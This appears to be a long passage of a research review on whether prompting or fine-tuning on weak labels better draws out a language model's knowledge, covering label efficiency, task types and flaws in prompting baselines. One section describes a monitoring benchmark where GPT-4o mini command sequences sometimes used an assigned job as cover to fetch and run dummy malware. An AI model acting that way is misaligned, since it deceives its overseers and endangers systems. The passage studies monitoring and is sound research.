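A prompt has to include all its examples every time the model answers a question, so adding examples takes more memory and computing time. Accuracy can also fall before the prompt reaches the model's length limit. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, the accuracy of four small models rose with the first few examples and then fell. Two Qwen2.5 models built for very long inputs could use more examples, but their accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900.

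Prompting is also limited because it leaves the weights fixed. In the Bayesian account described earlier, examples only make the model more certain which task the user wants, so further examples help little once it is nearly certain. On the 11 ordinary language tasks that Bornschein and colleagues tested, prompted accuracy often rose until the prompt held 10 to 20 examples and then levelled off.

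Prompting can fail on a task the model can't already do, even with hundreds of examples. Bornschein and colleagues gave Gemma-2 27B strings of 20 zeros and ones and asked it to say, at each digit, whether the sum so far was odd or even. With 300 examples in the prompt, the model got less than 2% of the strings right. Fine-tuning on about 100 examples raised that to 100%.

Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, argue that prompting would become inefficient even without these limits. They trained small networks to read noisy points from a curve and predict the next one. Because they had generated the curves themselves, they could calculate the best possible prediction from any number of points. They then compared the number of examples each needed to reach an accuracy level $r$:

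$$R(r) = \frac{N_{\text{prompted network}}(r)}{N_{\text{best possible}}(r)}$$

For undemanding levels of accuracy, $R$ was close to 1, so the network used its examples almost perfectly. For demanding levels it was often about 1.5, which means the network needed 60 examples where 40 would have been enough in principle. The paper also proves that avoiding this loss requires very strict conditions, and concludes that a larger model alone is unlikely to remove it. The networks had trained on prompts of 50 points but were tested on up to 100, so some of the measured loss may come from unfamiliar prompt lengths.

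Prompting can still improve slowly as it loses efficiency with more examples, and it doesn't always level off. *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025) cites earlier research in which accuracy kept rising with up to thousands of examples. On the odd-or-even task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached about 20% with 100 examples and was still improving, but a smaller model fine-tuned on far fewer examples did far better.

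### Training on prompts that contain examples

Since prompting works best with few labels and fine-tuning with many, several groups have combined them, as Mallen and Belrose did with two weak examples. In the last column of the Gemma-2 table, which shows this combination with gold labels, fine-tuning on few-shot prompts beat both other methods at every model size and with both amounts of data. On eight of the tasks, the first example in each prompt gave the largest gain over plain fine-tuning. Adding up to five gave small further gains, after which accuracy levelled off or declined. With about 150 examples, the 9-billion-weight model reached 78.7%, compared with 76.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro with prompting alone.

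The gain over plain fine-tuning was 9 to 17 points there, compared with at most 5 in the weak-label experiment. The tasks and models differ, so label quality is only one possible reason for the difference. Bornschein and colleagues also used every label both to train the model and to choose the training settings, by testing the model on each new example before training on it.

The benefit of fine-tuning also depends on the model. In *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025), a study of grading short written answers, training GPT-4o-mini on about 150 examples formatted as few-shot prompts raised its F1 score, which balances false alarms and misses, from 0.68 to 0.73. The same approach worked less well with Llama 3.1 8B. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) describes a related method that trains the model's internal encoding of the examples in a prompt.

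The choice of examples during training matters a lot. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four public models of 1 to 8 billion weights to translate, write database queries and convert requests into a formal notation. When the training prompts contained randomly chosen examples, the models gradually stopped using the examples in their prompts. If a test prompt included an example that closely matched the question, they did worse than models fine-tuned without examples. Training with the most similar examples preserved the ability to use a close match, but it made the models more likely to copy labels regardless of the question and, in most settings, worse at questions without a close match. Mixing random and similar examples avoided both problems.

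This may explain why the quality of the labels in the prompt mattered so little in Mallen and Belrose's experiments. If their two examples were drawn at random, training would have taught the student to rely on its weights and largely ignore those labels. A student trained with similar examples in its prompt would rely on the labels more, and with a weak supervisor it would copy more of the wrong ones.

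## On which tasks does prompting fall short?

Fine-tuning needs many more labels to overtake a prompt on some tasks than on others. Prompting works best when a short text can state the task and the pretrained model can already distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If either condition fails, prompting can fall well short of fine-tuning.

| | The model already tells right answers from wrong | The model does so poorly or not at all |
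|---|---|---|
| A prompt can state the task | Judging answers to simple science questions; guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | Naming the object in a rough doodle; solving Olympiad problems |
| A prompt cannot state the task, or leaves it out | Picking the poem a user prefers, when nobody has mentioned that the user likes the sun; sorting photographs with a model that takes no text | Working out from examples alone that the answer is an odd-or-even running sum |

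The columns differ only in degree, and a task can move from the right-hand column to the left when a stronger model is used. A clear prompt can also fail because another feature of the text is more salient to the model, or because the model can't find the answer without first writing out its reasoning.

### Beyond the seven benchmarks

The evidence that prompting catches up with naive fine-tuning in large models comes from seven language benchmarks that Burns and colleagues tested. All seven suit prompting because each task can be stated in a sentence or two and the largest models evidently knew most of the material already. Burns and colleagues also measured a prompted baseline for chess, but not for reward modelling, where naive fine-tuning did worst.

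In chess, the task set by the zero-shot prompt differs slightly from the one being scored. The pretraining data included games between players rated at least 1800 on the Elo scale of playing strength, so a prompted model should predict the move a good player would make. The answer to a puzzle, however, is the best move on the board. These are often the same move, which may be why the zero-shot baseline beat some students with much weaker supervisors.

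PGR on the puzzles was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. So the team tried a chain in which a small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models before the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off when the small model supervised the large one directly. In preliminary tests, the same method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

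Another chess experiment used correct labels but only easy puzzles, with a maximum rating somewhere between 800 and 1300. Models fine-tuned on tens of thousands of these did better than the zero-shot prompt over the whole test set. They improved on puzzles like the ones they trained on, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than the prompt and sometimes slightly worse.

Reward modelling is harder to place in the table. A prompt can ask which of two replies a person would prefer, but the gold labels record particular raters' choices, and a one-sentence prompt only roughly conveys those raters' instructions and habits. Naive fine-tuning on weak labels almost never achieved a performance gap recovered (PGR) above 0.2, even when the supervisor and student were close in size.

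The label-free training step mentioned earlier suggests that the task was not salient enough to the models. In that step, the team continued pretraining both the student and the ceiling model on the conversations and replies, without using the raters' preferences. This still raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2. The team cautioned that some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, and so could have leaked information about what good replies look like.

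A prompt with a few sample comparisons might have made the task more salient too. This is plausible because on Alpaca, the public helpfulness benchmark, one randomly labelled example worked almost as well as many gold-labelled ones. But OpenAI's reward-modelling data is proprietary, so outside researchers can't check whether the same is true there.

### Tasks that a prompt leaves unstated

Wen and colleagues expected any label-free method to fail on their poem task, where their own algorithm did no better than guessing. They imagined a user who likes poems about the sun, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun". They counted that poem as the better one, but asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama only which poem was better.

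Such a model can easily spot the word "sun", but it had no indication that the word mattered. An instruction to prefer poems that mention the sun would presumably have solved the task, so this isn't a limit of prompting in general. The task represents cases where users can't put a preference into words or don't think to do so. These cases are probably common, since people often find it easier to recognise what they want than to describe it.

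Labels can convey such a preference even if many of them are wrong. Suppose the user's rule is one of 1,000 rules that the model considers equally likely. Picking out one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. A correct yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit. A label that is right with probability $w$, with errors at random, supplies at most

$$1 + w\log_2 w + (1-w)\log_2(1-w)$$

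bits. For a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, this is about 0.12 bits, so the student needs at least 84 weak labels where 10 correct ones might do. Five weak labels in a prompt carry about 0.6 bits in total, which is far too little, while the thousands in a typical fine-tuning set carry hundreds of bits. These are theoretical minimums, and they assume that the supervisor has learned the user's rule. Under those conditions, fine-tuning on weak labels should easily beat a short prompt that leaves the rule out.

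Prompting can't work on models that don't accept instructions. Burns and colleagues used two such models to get around the overlap between pretraining text and test tasks. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the strong students were DINO models, which learned to represent images from pictures without category labels. A DINO model turns a picture into a list of numbers, so it can't be asked in words whether the picture shows a beagle.

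AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The researchers left the DINO models' weights unchanged, trained a linear probe on each model's output using AlexNet's labels, and tested the probes on another 10,000 photographs.

| Strong student | AlexNet | Student with AlexNet's labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
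| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both DINO students were more accurate than AlexNet, their supervisor. The larger student was the more accurate of the two, but it recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own ceiling, because that ceiling was much higher. No prompt could have produced these gains. Without labels, nothing ties a pattern in a DINO model's output to a particular category, so neither student could have done better than chance, which is one in a thousand. The pretrained models had evidently learned to separate many of the categories, and the probe learned from AlexNet's labels which was which.

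The experiment does not perfectly match the language results, because it trained only the probe, while naive fine-tuning changes the student's own weights. Researchers still use this setup. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), for example, pairs AlexNet with the larger DINO model in its image experiments.

### When pictures and words go together

Prompting becomes possible again with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers that a user can compare directly. To classify an image, the user compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest match. The prompt can therefore always name the categories, and zero-shot accuracy depends on how well CLIP distinguishes them in the type of image being classified.

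Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, used a dataset of 345 kinds of object, each shown in six visual styles. Zero-shot CLIP did worse on QuickDraw, a set of doodles from an online drawing game. They attributed this to how much the doodles differ from CLIP's training images.

They also proposed a way to train CLIP on weak labels. It keeps one list of numbers, a prototype, for each category. Each prototype starts as CLIP's encoding of the zero-shot prompt, "a photo of a" followed by the category name, and training then adjusts it to fit the weak labels. The table compares this method with a linear probe trained in the ordinary way on the categories the supervisor chose.

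| Style | Supervisor | Linear probe on weak labels | Prototypes that start from the prompt | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.2% | 67.0% | 73.1% | 74.3% |
| Infographics | 31.7% | 30.6% | 46.1% | 50.8% |
| Paintings | 67.9% | 64.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| QuickDraw doodles | 46.7% | 45.6% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| Photographs | 85.1% | 82.7% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Sketches | 52.3% | 55.3% | 64.0% | 66.6% |

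The ordinary probe did worse than its supervisor on five of the six styles, but a probe trained on the supervisor's full probabilities as soft labels beat the supervisor on five of the six. The prototypes did better than both probes on every style except QuickDraw, where the soft-label probe was ahead by 0.2 points. Starting from the prompt should help least on QuickDraw's doodles. There was also little to gain there by any method, because even gold labels put CLIP only about three points ahead of the supervisor.

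The confidence loss did very badly on the styles that were hardest for the models. With a linear probe, it scored 30.6% on doodles and 18.4% on infographics, far below the supervisor. Rewarding a student's confident predictions lowers its accuracy if many of them are wrong. The method may also suit this task poorly because Burns and colleagues designed its balancing step for tasks with only a few possible labels.

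Li and colleagues did not report zero-shot accuracies, so it is unclear how much the weak labels improved on the prompt alone. On infographics, the prototypes closed three quarters of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, but the prompt they started from may already have been better than the supervisor.

### When another feature is more salient

Canavan and colleagues studied cases where the prompt states the task and the model answers a different question. In their test on fact-checked political statements, the two versions of the prompt differed mainly in one line, which claimed either that the statement was factually correct or that it was politically left-wing. The model had to say whether the claim was true. Nearly every method tracked politics more closely than truth, even when the claim was about factual correctness.

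That result is ambiguous on its own because checking politicians' statements takes detailed knowledge, which the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 base model may have lacked. However, one family of probe ensembles followed truth more closely than politics, so the model's internal activity must have contained some information about which statements were true.

The test on comments from a news site doesn't have this problem, because recognising sexual content takes no specialist knowledge. The prompt contained a claim that a comment was either toxic or sexually explicit. When the claim was about explicit content, the answers from every method except bootstrapped few-shot prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The probe ensembles that helped with the political statements didn't help here.

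The cleanest comparison used GSM8K, because the researchers could test the same problems with and without a distraction. Each prompt contained a problem and two solutions, one of them correct, and the task was to determine whether the first was better. When the prompt included a professor who agreed with one of the solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 points. Most lost less than 5 when the researchers instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and less than 2 when they changed the tense of one solution.

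A simple model gives a sense of how large the professor's effect is. Suppose a model scores $a$ without the distraction and follows the professor on a share $s$ of the problems. The professor is right half the time, so the model's accuracy is

$$(1-s)\,a + \frac{s}{2}$$

If $a$ is 75%, a loss of 10 points means that the model follows the professor on 40% of the problems. This loss may partly reflect sensible use of misleading evidence, because professors are usually right about school mathematics and the prompt gave no hint that this one's answers were random. The professor test is therefore a weaker example of a model ignoring its instructions than the comments are.

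A clear, detailed prompt was also not enough on a security task in which the model had to say whether a sequence of ten computer commands looked suspicious. GPT-4o mini had written most of the commands, either while honestly doing an assigned job or while using the job as cover to try to download and run dummy malware. The prompt listed warning signs, such as encoded text and commands with no clear connection to the job. The researchers built the task mainly to study what happens when almost all the training examples are safe, but the methods did poorly even when half were malicious.

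In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attributed this to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths in this data, so length could only distract. Another feature could have made the task easier than it should be, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. A method could therefore have done well just by recognising the weaker model's style.

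Canavan and colleagues also tested several linear probes trained without labels, alongside the prompts and the easy-to-hard probe described earlier. Every method took the model's answer in one step, with no written reasoning. They did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so it remains open whether weak labels would have fixed the problem.

Even a modest number of weak labels might show whether the user meant truth or political stance. The two were uncorrelated in the political statements, so they would call for different labels on about 50 of every 100 statements. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time would match truth on about 35 of those and political stance on about 15. But this works only if the supervisor doesn't follow politics itself. If truth and politics were correlated in its training data, it could learn politics as a shortcut and pass it on to the student.

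### Answers that need working

On open-ended problems, a model may fail even when the prompt states the task perfectly, unless it writes out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought). In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a base model on a much smaller chat model's answers to GSM8K problems, once with the working included and once without.

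| | With written working | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 74.8% | 14.6% |
| Student with weak labels | 75.2% | 13.6% |
| Strong ceiling | 80.4% | 30.9% |
| PGR | 0.07 | −0.06 |

Without written working, the student did worse than its supervisor, and with written working it gained less than half a point. The gain was much larger with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, where naive fine-tuning on written solutions raised accuracy from the supervisor's 48.4% to 62.4%, a PGR of 0.51. Shi and colleagues also labelled the comparison in the table as a DeepSeek result, but its figures with written working match those they report elsewhere for Llama 3. They ran the same comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, but two of their answer-only figures for MATH are identical to those for GSM8K, which looks like a copying error.

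Shi and colleagues suggest that a student model can check each step of written working and learn how to break a problem down, but learns nothing useful from a wrong final number. A simpler reason is that neither model could do much of this arithmetic without writing out the steps. Even the student fine-tuned on correct answers got only 31% right, and about 85% of the supervisor's answers were wrong.

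Wrong labels also do more damage on open-ended problems because disagreeing with them is not enough. On a yes-or-no question, a student that rejects a wrong label is automatically right. On a mathematics problem it may just be wrong in a different way. The earlier formula for a student's accuracy then needs one more factor:

$$\text{student accuracy} = w\,c + (1-w)(1-e)\,r$$

As before, $w$ is the supervisor's accuracy, and the student repeats a share $c$ of the supervisor's correct answers and a share $e$ of its errors. The new factor, $r$, is how often the student is right when it rejects a wrong answer. In an invented example, the supervisor is right 25% of the time, and the student repeats 80% of its correct answers and none of its errors. The student scores 57.5% if $r$ is 0.5, but only 35% if training on bad solutions has lowered $r$ to 0.2.

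Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on thousands of a weak model's solutions can do much worse than putting four of them in the prompt described earlier.

| Test | Strong model | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Four weak examples in the prompt | Naive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2 70B | Gemma 2B | 25.2% | 56.5% | 29.0% |
| OlympicArena | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B (chat) | 11.8% | 8.6% | 12.5% |

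On GSM8K, prompting with weak examples beat fine-tuning on weak labels by more than 27 points. About three quarters of the supervisor's solutions were probably wrong, and fine-tuning trained the student to imitate them. In the prompt, the examples mainly showed the student how to lay out a solution, and it used its own skill to solve the problems. It needed the examples, since its zero-shot accuracy was far lower. Selecting them more carefully raised accuracy to 64.1%. On MATH, with the same pair of models, the student scored 10.0% after naive fine-tuning, below its supervisor's 11.6%.

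Yang and colleagues then moved to Llama 3 70B. In preliminary tests on GSM8K and MATH, prompting brought out most of what the model could do, and fine-tuning changed little or made it worse. They therefore switched to OlympicArena, a set of Olympiad-level problems, where the prompted model instead did worse than the much smaller supervisor. The supervisor was a chat model and the student a base model, so the student may have lacked practice in answering questions as well as the necessary skill. The test set was also small. Of its 313 problems, the prompted model solved 27, the supervisor 37 and the fine-tuned student 39. The prompted model's deficit is suggestive, but the fine-tuned student's lead over its supervisor is only two problems.

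Both teams got better results by filtering the weak solutions before training. Shi and colleagues had the supervisor solve each problem ten times and kept only problems where enough of its answers agreed. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, this raised the student from 75.2% to 80.3% at the best cut-off, almost matching the ceiling. Stricter cut-offs removed hard problems along with wrong answers. On MATH, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale as the cut-off rose, and a student trained only on problems where all ten answers agreed did worse than its supervisor. Yang and colleagues trained on both models' solutions to the problems where the two models' answers agreed. The best students trained on this filtered data reached 60.1% on GSM8K, twice the result of naive fine-tuning but less than 4 points above the original four-example prompt.

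## What makes a prompting baseline too low or too high?

Some of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning comes from details that have little to do with either method, such as where the prompt ends, which words count as answers, and how often the experimenters looked at gold labels. These details can change a prompted score by ten points or more. On the author-gender task, Wen and colleagues measured a zero-shot score of about 65%, while Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for the same model, perhaps partly because of the prompt format. That difference is larger than five of the six gains over the supervisor that Lang and colleagues got from naive fine-tuning.

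### A space at the end of the prompt

Wen and colleagues' prompts, including those for Internal Coherence Maximization, end with a stray space, which matters because of how the tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Llama tokenizers usually attach a space to the front of the word after it, so " Paris" is a single token and the natural continuation of "The capital of France is". If the prompt already ends with a space, the next word has to come without one, and text split that way is rare in the training data, with numbers the main exception. In Shrivastava and colleagues' example, adding the space made the model continue with "1300KM from Spain".

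In this situation, the model gives most of its probability to numbers, but a prompted classifier still produces a label because it compares only the probabilities of "True" and "False", however small they are. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with randomly labelled examples by more.

The space therefore explains only part of the near-chance zero-shot scores. Wen and colleagues used a prompt they called "highly optimized", which Anthropic wrote to make pretrained models behave like general assistants. A prompt that works well for conversation can still work poorly for True-or-False questions. The space may also have lowered the scores of self-labelling, which puts many examples in the same format into one long prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues could not rerun the algorithm without the space, so the self-labelling scores they compare their own methods with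 may be too low.

### One prompt is one draw

Small changes in format can change a prompt's score even when none of them is a mistake. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only capitals, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median difference between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76. Larger models, extra examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

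A prompt format that suits one model may not suit another. When one Llama 2 model beat another of a different size by at least 2 points under one format, it lost by at least 2 points under another format about 14% of the time. This is a problem for any study that compares models of different sizes using one fixed prompt.

Newer models are also sensitive to prompt wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that rewording a prompt changes both models' scores and their ranking. *MYOPIA* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, tried ten wordings of each zero-shot instruction. With one wording, one model's score on a traffic-sign dataset fell below 6%, probably because the model stopped answering in the required format. The paper's main result for that dataset happened to use one of the better wordings.

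A rough calculation shows what this means for the 2023 comparison across model sizes, which used one prompt for each of seven tasks. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tested about nine prompts per dataset on several older models and found that zero-shot accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across prompts. If the same spread applied to the OpenAI models, and a lucky prompt on one task said nothing about the next, the seven-task average would have a standard deviation of

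$$\frac{6.9}{\sqrt{7}} \approx 2.6 \text{ points}$$

from the choice of prompts alone. That would not hide the large gap at small sizes. It could easily shift the size at which the prompting and fine-tuning curves cross.

### Digits as answers

The OpenAI prompts define "1" and "0" as the answers, so a base model has to read and apply that definition, whereas "True" and "False" already have the intended meaning. Pan and colleagues' experiments with arbitrary numbers as labels suggest that having to apply a definition hurts small models much more than large ones.

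*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) shows that the choice of answer words can hurt prompting without hurting fine-tuning. It tested small models on film reviews with three prompt styles. Prompted accuracy was similar with two of them but dropped sharply with the third, which used "good" and "bad" as the answers. After fine-tuning with the standard prompt, the models did well with all three styles.

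Burns and colleagues started their fine-tuned classifiers from the same two digits, but the classifiers then learned what the digits stood for from thousands of labels, while the prompted models had at most five examples. The digits therefore probably made the prompting baseline too low for small students, and some of the baseline's steep rise with model size may come from larger models handling the digits better. Rerunning the seven tasks with words as answers would test this.

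### A cut-off in the wrong place

A prompted model can rank answers well and still label them badly. For example, it might give every correct answer a higher probability of being true than every wrong one, but set all the probabilities too high.

| Proposed answer | Gold label | Model's probability of "True" | Label with a 50% cut-off | Label if the top half is marked True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
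| A | True | 0.92 | True | True |
| B | True | 0.85 | True | True |
| C | True | 0.74 | True | True |
| D | False | 0.66 | True | False |
| E | False | 0.61 | True | False |
| F | False | 0.40 | False | False |

The model scores 67% with the usual cut-off and 100% with a cut-off of 0.70. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found a similar real case in *Calibrate Before Use*, where one GPT-3 prompt for judging sentiment produced many false positives with a cut-off of 0.50, but raising it to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy.

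"Calibrate Before Use" traces shifts in few-shot accuracy to three biases. The model tends to predict words that are common in its pretraining text, labels that appear often in the prompt, and labels near the end of the prompt. With three positive examples followed by one negative, a small GPT-3 model answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. Changing only the order of four examples could move accuracy from 54% to 93%.

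The OpenAI team's 5-shot prompts have a version of this problem. Five examples can't be split equally between two labels, so one label always has a majority, which pushes the model towards it. The team reports no correction for this. The fine-tuned students could learn a suitable cut-off from their roughly balanced training data.

It is possible to correct the cut-off without labels. Zhao and colleagues put a meaningless input such as "N/A" in place of the test item and recorded the model's probability for each answer, $p_{\text{N/A}}$. They then divided the model's probabilities on real items by these values. With two answers, the model now says "True" when

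$$\frac{p}{p_{\text{N/A}}} > \frac{1-p}{1-p_{\text{N/A}}}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > p_{\text{N/A}}$$

The correction replaces the 50% cut-off with the probability the model gives to an empty question. It raised average accuracy by up to 30 points on some tasks.

Burns, Ye and colleagues instead chose the cut-off that made the model's answers split evenly, as in the last column of the table. This raised average zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The method needs no labels for individual items, but it assumes that half of them are true. If only 10% were true, marking half of them True would cap accuracy at 60%, while a model that always answered "False" would score 90%.

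When the class balance is unknown, a few gold labels may be the only reliable way to set the cut-off. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a zero-shot detector of misbehaviour by AI systems on 31 benchmarks. The detector's median F1 score was 0.706 with a 50% cut-off, 0.793 with a cut-off fitted to ten labelled items and 0.822 with one fitted to more. A label-free correction for the share of positive cases made the detector worse. A ranking measure such as AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so it is worth reporting alongside accuracy.

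### Answers without working

Almost all the prompted classifiers in these comparisons answer with one token. This lets the experimenter read off a probability, but it lowers the baseline wherever the model would do better by reasoning first. For the computer-command task from the previous section, Canavan and colleagues took a prompt that asked a monitoring model to reason before judging and changed it to ask for an immediate Yes or No. The methods' poor results on that task may therefore understate what a prompt could do.

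Reasoning can also change which kind of prompt is the stronger baseline. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that recent models that write out their working were already accurate on GSM8K and MATH with no examples. Better examples helped a little in some settings and generally did better than the standard eight-example prompt. A study that reported only a few-shot score could therefore set the baseline too low.

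Limiting the prompted model to a one-token answer is fair if the fine-tuned student is a classifier, which also answers in one step. Letting only the prompted model reason first would favour prompting. If the student trained on written solutions, the prompted model should be allowed to reason too.

### The supervision inside a chat model

A chat model is a natural choice of baseline because it usually does better than a base model with a plain instruction, but it has also been trained with human supervision, which for Llama 2 included 3 million preference judgements. Comparing a prompted chat model with a base model fine-tuned on weak labels therefore compares two forms of supervision, and the chat model may have had more.

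A prompting baseline can be too high because the model has already trained on the test data. Burns, Ye and colleagues tested T0, a model that other researchers had trained on many labelled datasets. It scored 87.9% zero-shot, while the other five models averaged 62.8%. T0 had trained on nine of the ten test datasets, including some of the test items, so the team left it out of their averages.

Prompting a chat model, which has had extra human training, does not always raise the baseline much. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, base models fine-tuned on their own labels beat prompted chat models by a wide margin on all three main benchmarks. The chat models also fell short of the base model's full ability on the author gender task.

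The right baseline depends on the experiment's purpose. Someone choosing a tool should compare against the best chat model available, since its supervision has already been provided. Someone asking what the weak labels contributed should prompt the same base model they fine-tuned on those labels.

### Prompts chosen with the answers in hand

Trying several prompts and reporting the best one makes a baseline too high if the choice relies on gold labels. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed across prompts, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With the standard deviation of 6.9 points that Burns, Ye and colleagues measured, that is a gain of more than 10 points. The chosen prompt may really be better, but nobody could have identified it without gold labels.

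*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) tested choosing prompts using only the few examples that go into them. These prompts performed barely better than randomly chosen ones and much worse than prompts selected with many held-out labels. The paper concludes that earlier work may have greatly overestimated few-shot ability.

*Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) shows a careful way to choose prompts when gold labels are allowed. It compared prompted models with smaller, fully trained classifiers at identifying which of 19 human values a sentence expresses. For each model, the study tried four zero-shot styles and prompts with 1 to 20 examples, chose the best on separate validation data, and used the test set once. This is a fair comparison with a classifier trained on gold labels, but it would favor the prompted models over a student trained on weak labels unless the student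 could also use the validation labels.

### Balanced data, familiar questions and leaked answers

Most benchmarks have balanced classes, which helps the even-split cut-off, just as it helps the confidence loss and self-labelling. The OpenAI team balanced the classes by dropping items from any dataset in which one class made up more than 55%. Using balanced data is fair as long as both prompting and fine-tuning benefit from it.

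Presenting items in pairs also raises accuracy. Canavan and colleagues put a right and a wrong solution in the same GSM8K prompt and asked which was better, while Wen and colleagues showed one solution at a time. If a model's scores for right and wrong solutions follow two normal curves of equal width, 70% accuracy on single solutions becomes about 77% on pairs. This gain comes entirely from the format, so accuracies from the two formats are not directly comparable.

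A baseline can also be too high because the questions were in the model's training data. The OpenAI team thought this was highly likely for simple science questions like those in SciQ. Wen and colleagues argued that memorized answers were less of a worry in their experiments, partly because Llama's zero-shot scores were close to chance. But a better prompt raised several of those scores considerably, so the low scores are weak evidence that the questions were not in the training data. Their other reasons are stronger. They had turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into True-or-False tasks that looked different from the originals, and they cited evidence of serious leakage in Qwen models but not in Llama models.

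The consistency rule that Wen and colleagues used on TruthfulQA, which groups answers by their gold labels, leaks answers more directly. An invented example shows how much this can be worth. Suppose a model is certain, and right, about 40% of the answers and guesses on the rest. Judging each answer alone, it scores

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 70\%$$

Now suppose each question has four answers and the rule links all their labels. One certain answer settles the other three, and the chance that at least one of the four is certain is $1 - 0.6^4$, or about 87%. Accuracy rises to

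$$0.87 + 0.13 \times 0.5 \approx 94\%$$

with no change in what the model knows. The real gain is probably smaller, since a model that is unsure of one answer to a question is likely to be unsure of the others. Still, a student trained on weak labels shouldn't have to match a self-labelling score on TruthfulQA unless it can use the same rule.

### Gold labels behind the fine-tuned student

Gold labels can leak into fine-tuning in even more places, because every run needs a learning rate, a number of passes through the data and a stopping point. For example, stopping at the best point according to gold labels raised the OpenAI students' performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.05 on reward modelling. On the language tasks, it raised the median PGR across all pairs of models by about 0.15 over training to the end, and by about 0.10 over stopping when accuracy on held-out weak labels was best.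 The team did not use gold stopping for its main results and noted that the best score on a noisy test curve somewhat overstates the student's true accuracy.

Gold labels still influenced the method somewhat, because the team checked its students against them many times while developing its techniques, although it set aside GPT-4 and about half the language tasks until the end. The prompts, by contrast, were one simple instruction per task. If anything, this difference in effort favours fine-tuning with the confidence loss, the one method that generally did better than prompting in the largest models.

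Earlier research on weak labels had a more serious version of this problem. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, re-examined methods for training on labels from sources such as keyword rules. These methods appeared to need only weak labels, but researchers had chosen settings and stopping points using gold validation sets, often with thousands of items. Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with RoBERTa, a small language model, on eight datasets. When they used weak labels for validation, the methods barely beat the weak labels and did no better than with randomly chosen settings.

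They then trained directly on the gold validation labels. In most of the classification tasks, 10 to 20 gold examples per class were enough to match or beat one of the best weak-label methods. The weak labels came mostly from simple rules, and the model was tiny by current standards, so the result does not transfer directly to a large student supervised by a small model. But in either setting, a gold label used to decide when to stop training could instead have been put in the prompt or trained on, so Mallen and Belrose were right to count it in their budgets.

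Label-free probes get a similar advantage. Contrast-Consistent Search, introduced by Burns, Ye and colleagues, looks inside a model for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The method doesn't identify which end of the direction means "true", so they reported whichever reading was more accurate. When Wen and colleagues used the method as a baseline, they also reported its result from the best layer of the network. The probe still scored at least 10 points below self-labelling on every benchmark, so this advantage didn't change which method did better, but it could in a closer comparison.

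### A fair comparison

An experiment that asks what weak labels add to a prompt should meet these conditions:

1. **The same base model on both sides.** A chat model can be an extra baseline, with its human supervision stated.
2. **The same unlabelled data.** The student sees thousands of questions, so the prompted model should be able to use them too, for example to set its cut-off or to label its own examples.
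3. **Prompts fixed without gold labels.** The researchers check that the answer tokens fit the tokenizer and correct the cut-off by a label-free method. If they do use gold labels, for prompts or for stopping, both sides get the same number and the paper reports it.
4. **Several prompts, with their spread.** Five to ten wordings, and several draws and orders of the examples, give a mean and a range. The best prompt belongs in the paper only as a ceiling.
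5. **Zero-shot and few-shot scores at every model size**, with the source of the few-shot labels stated and the same allowance for written reasoning as the student has.

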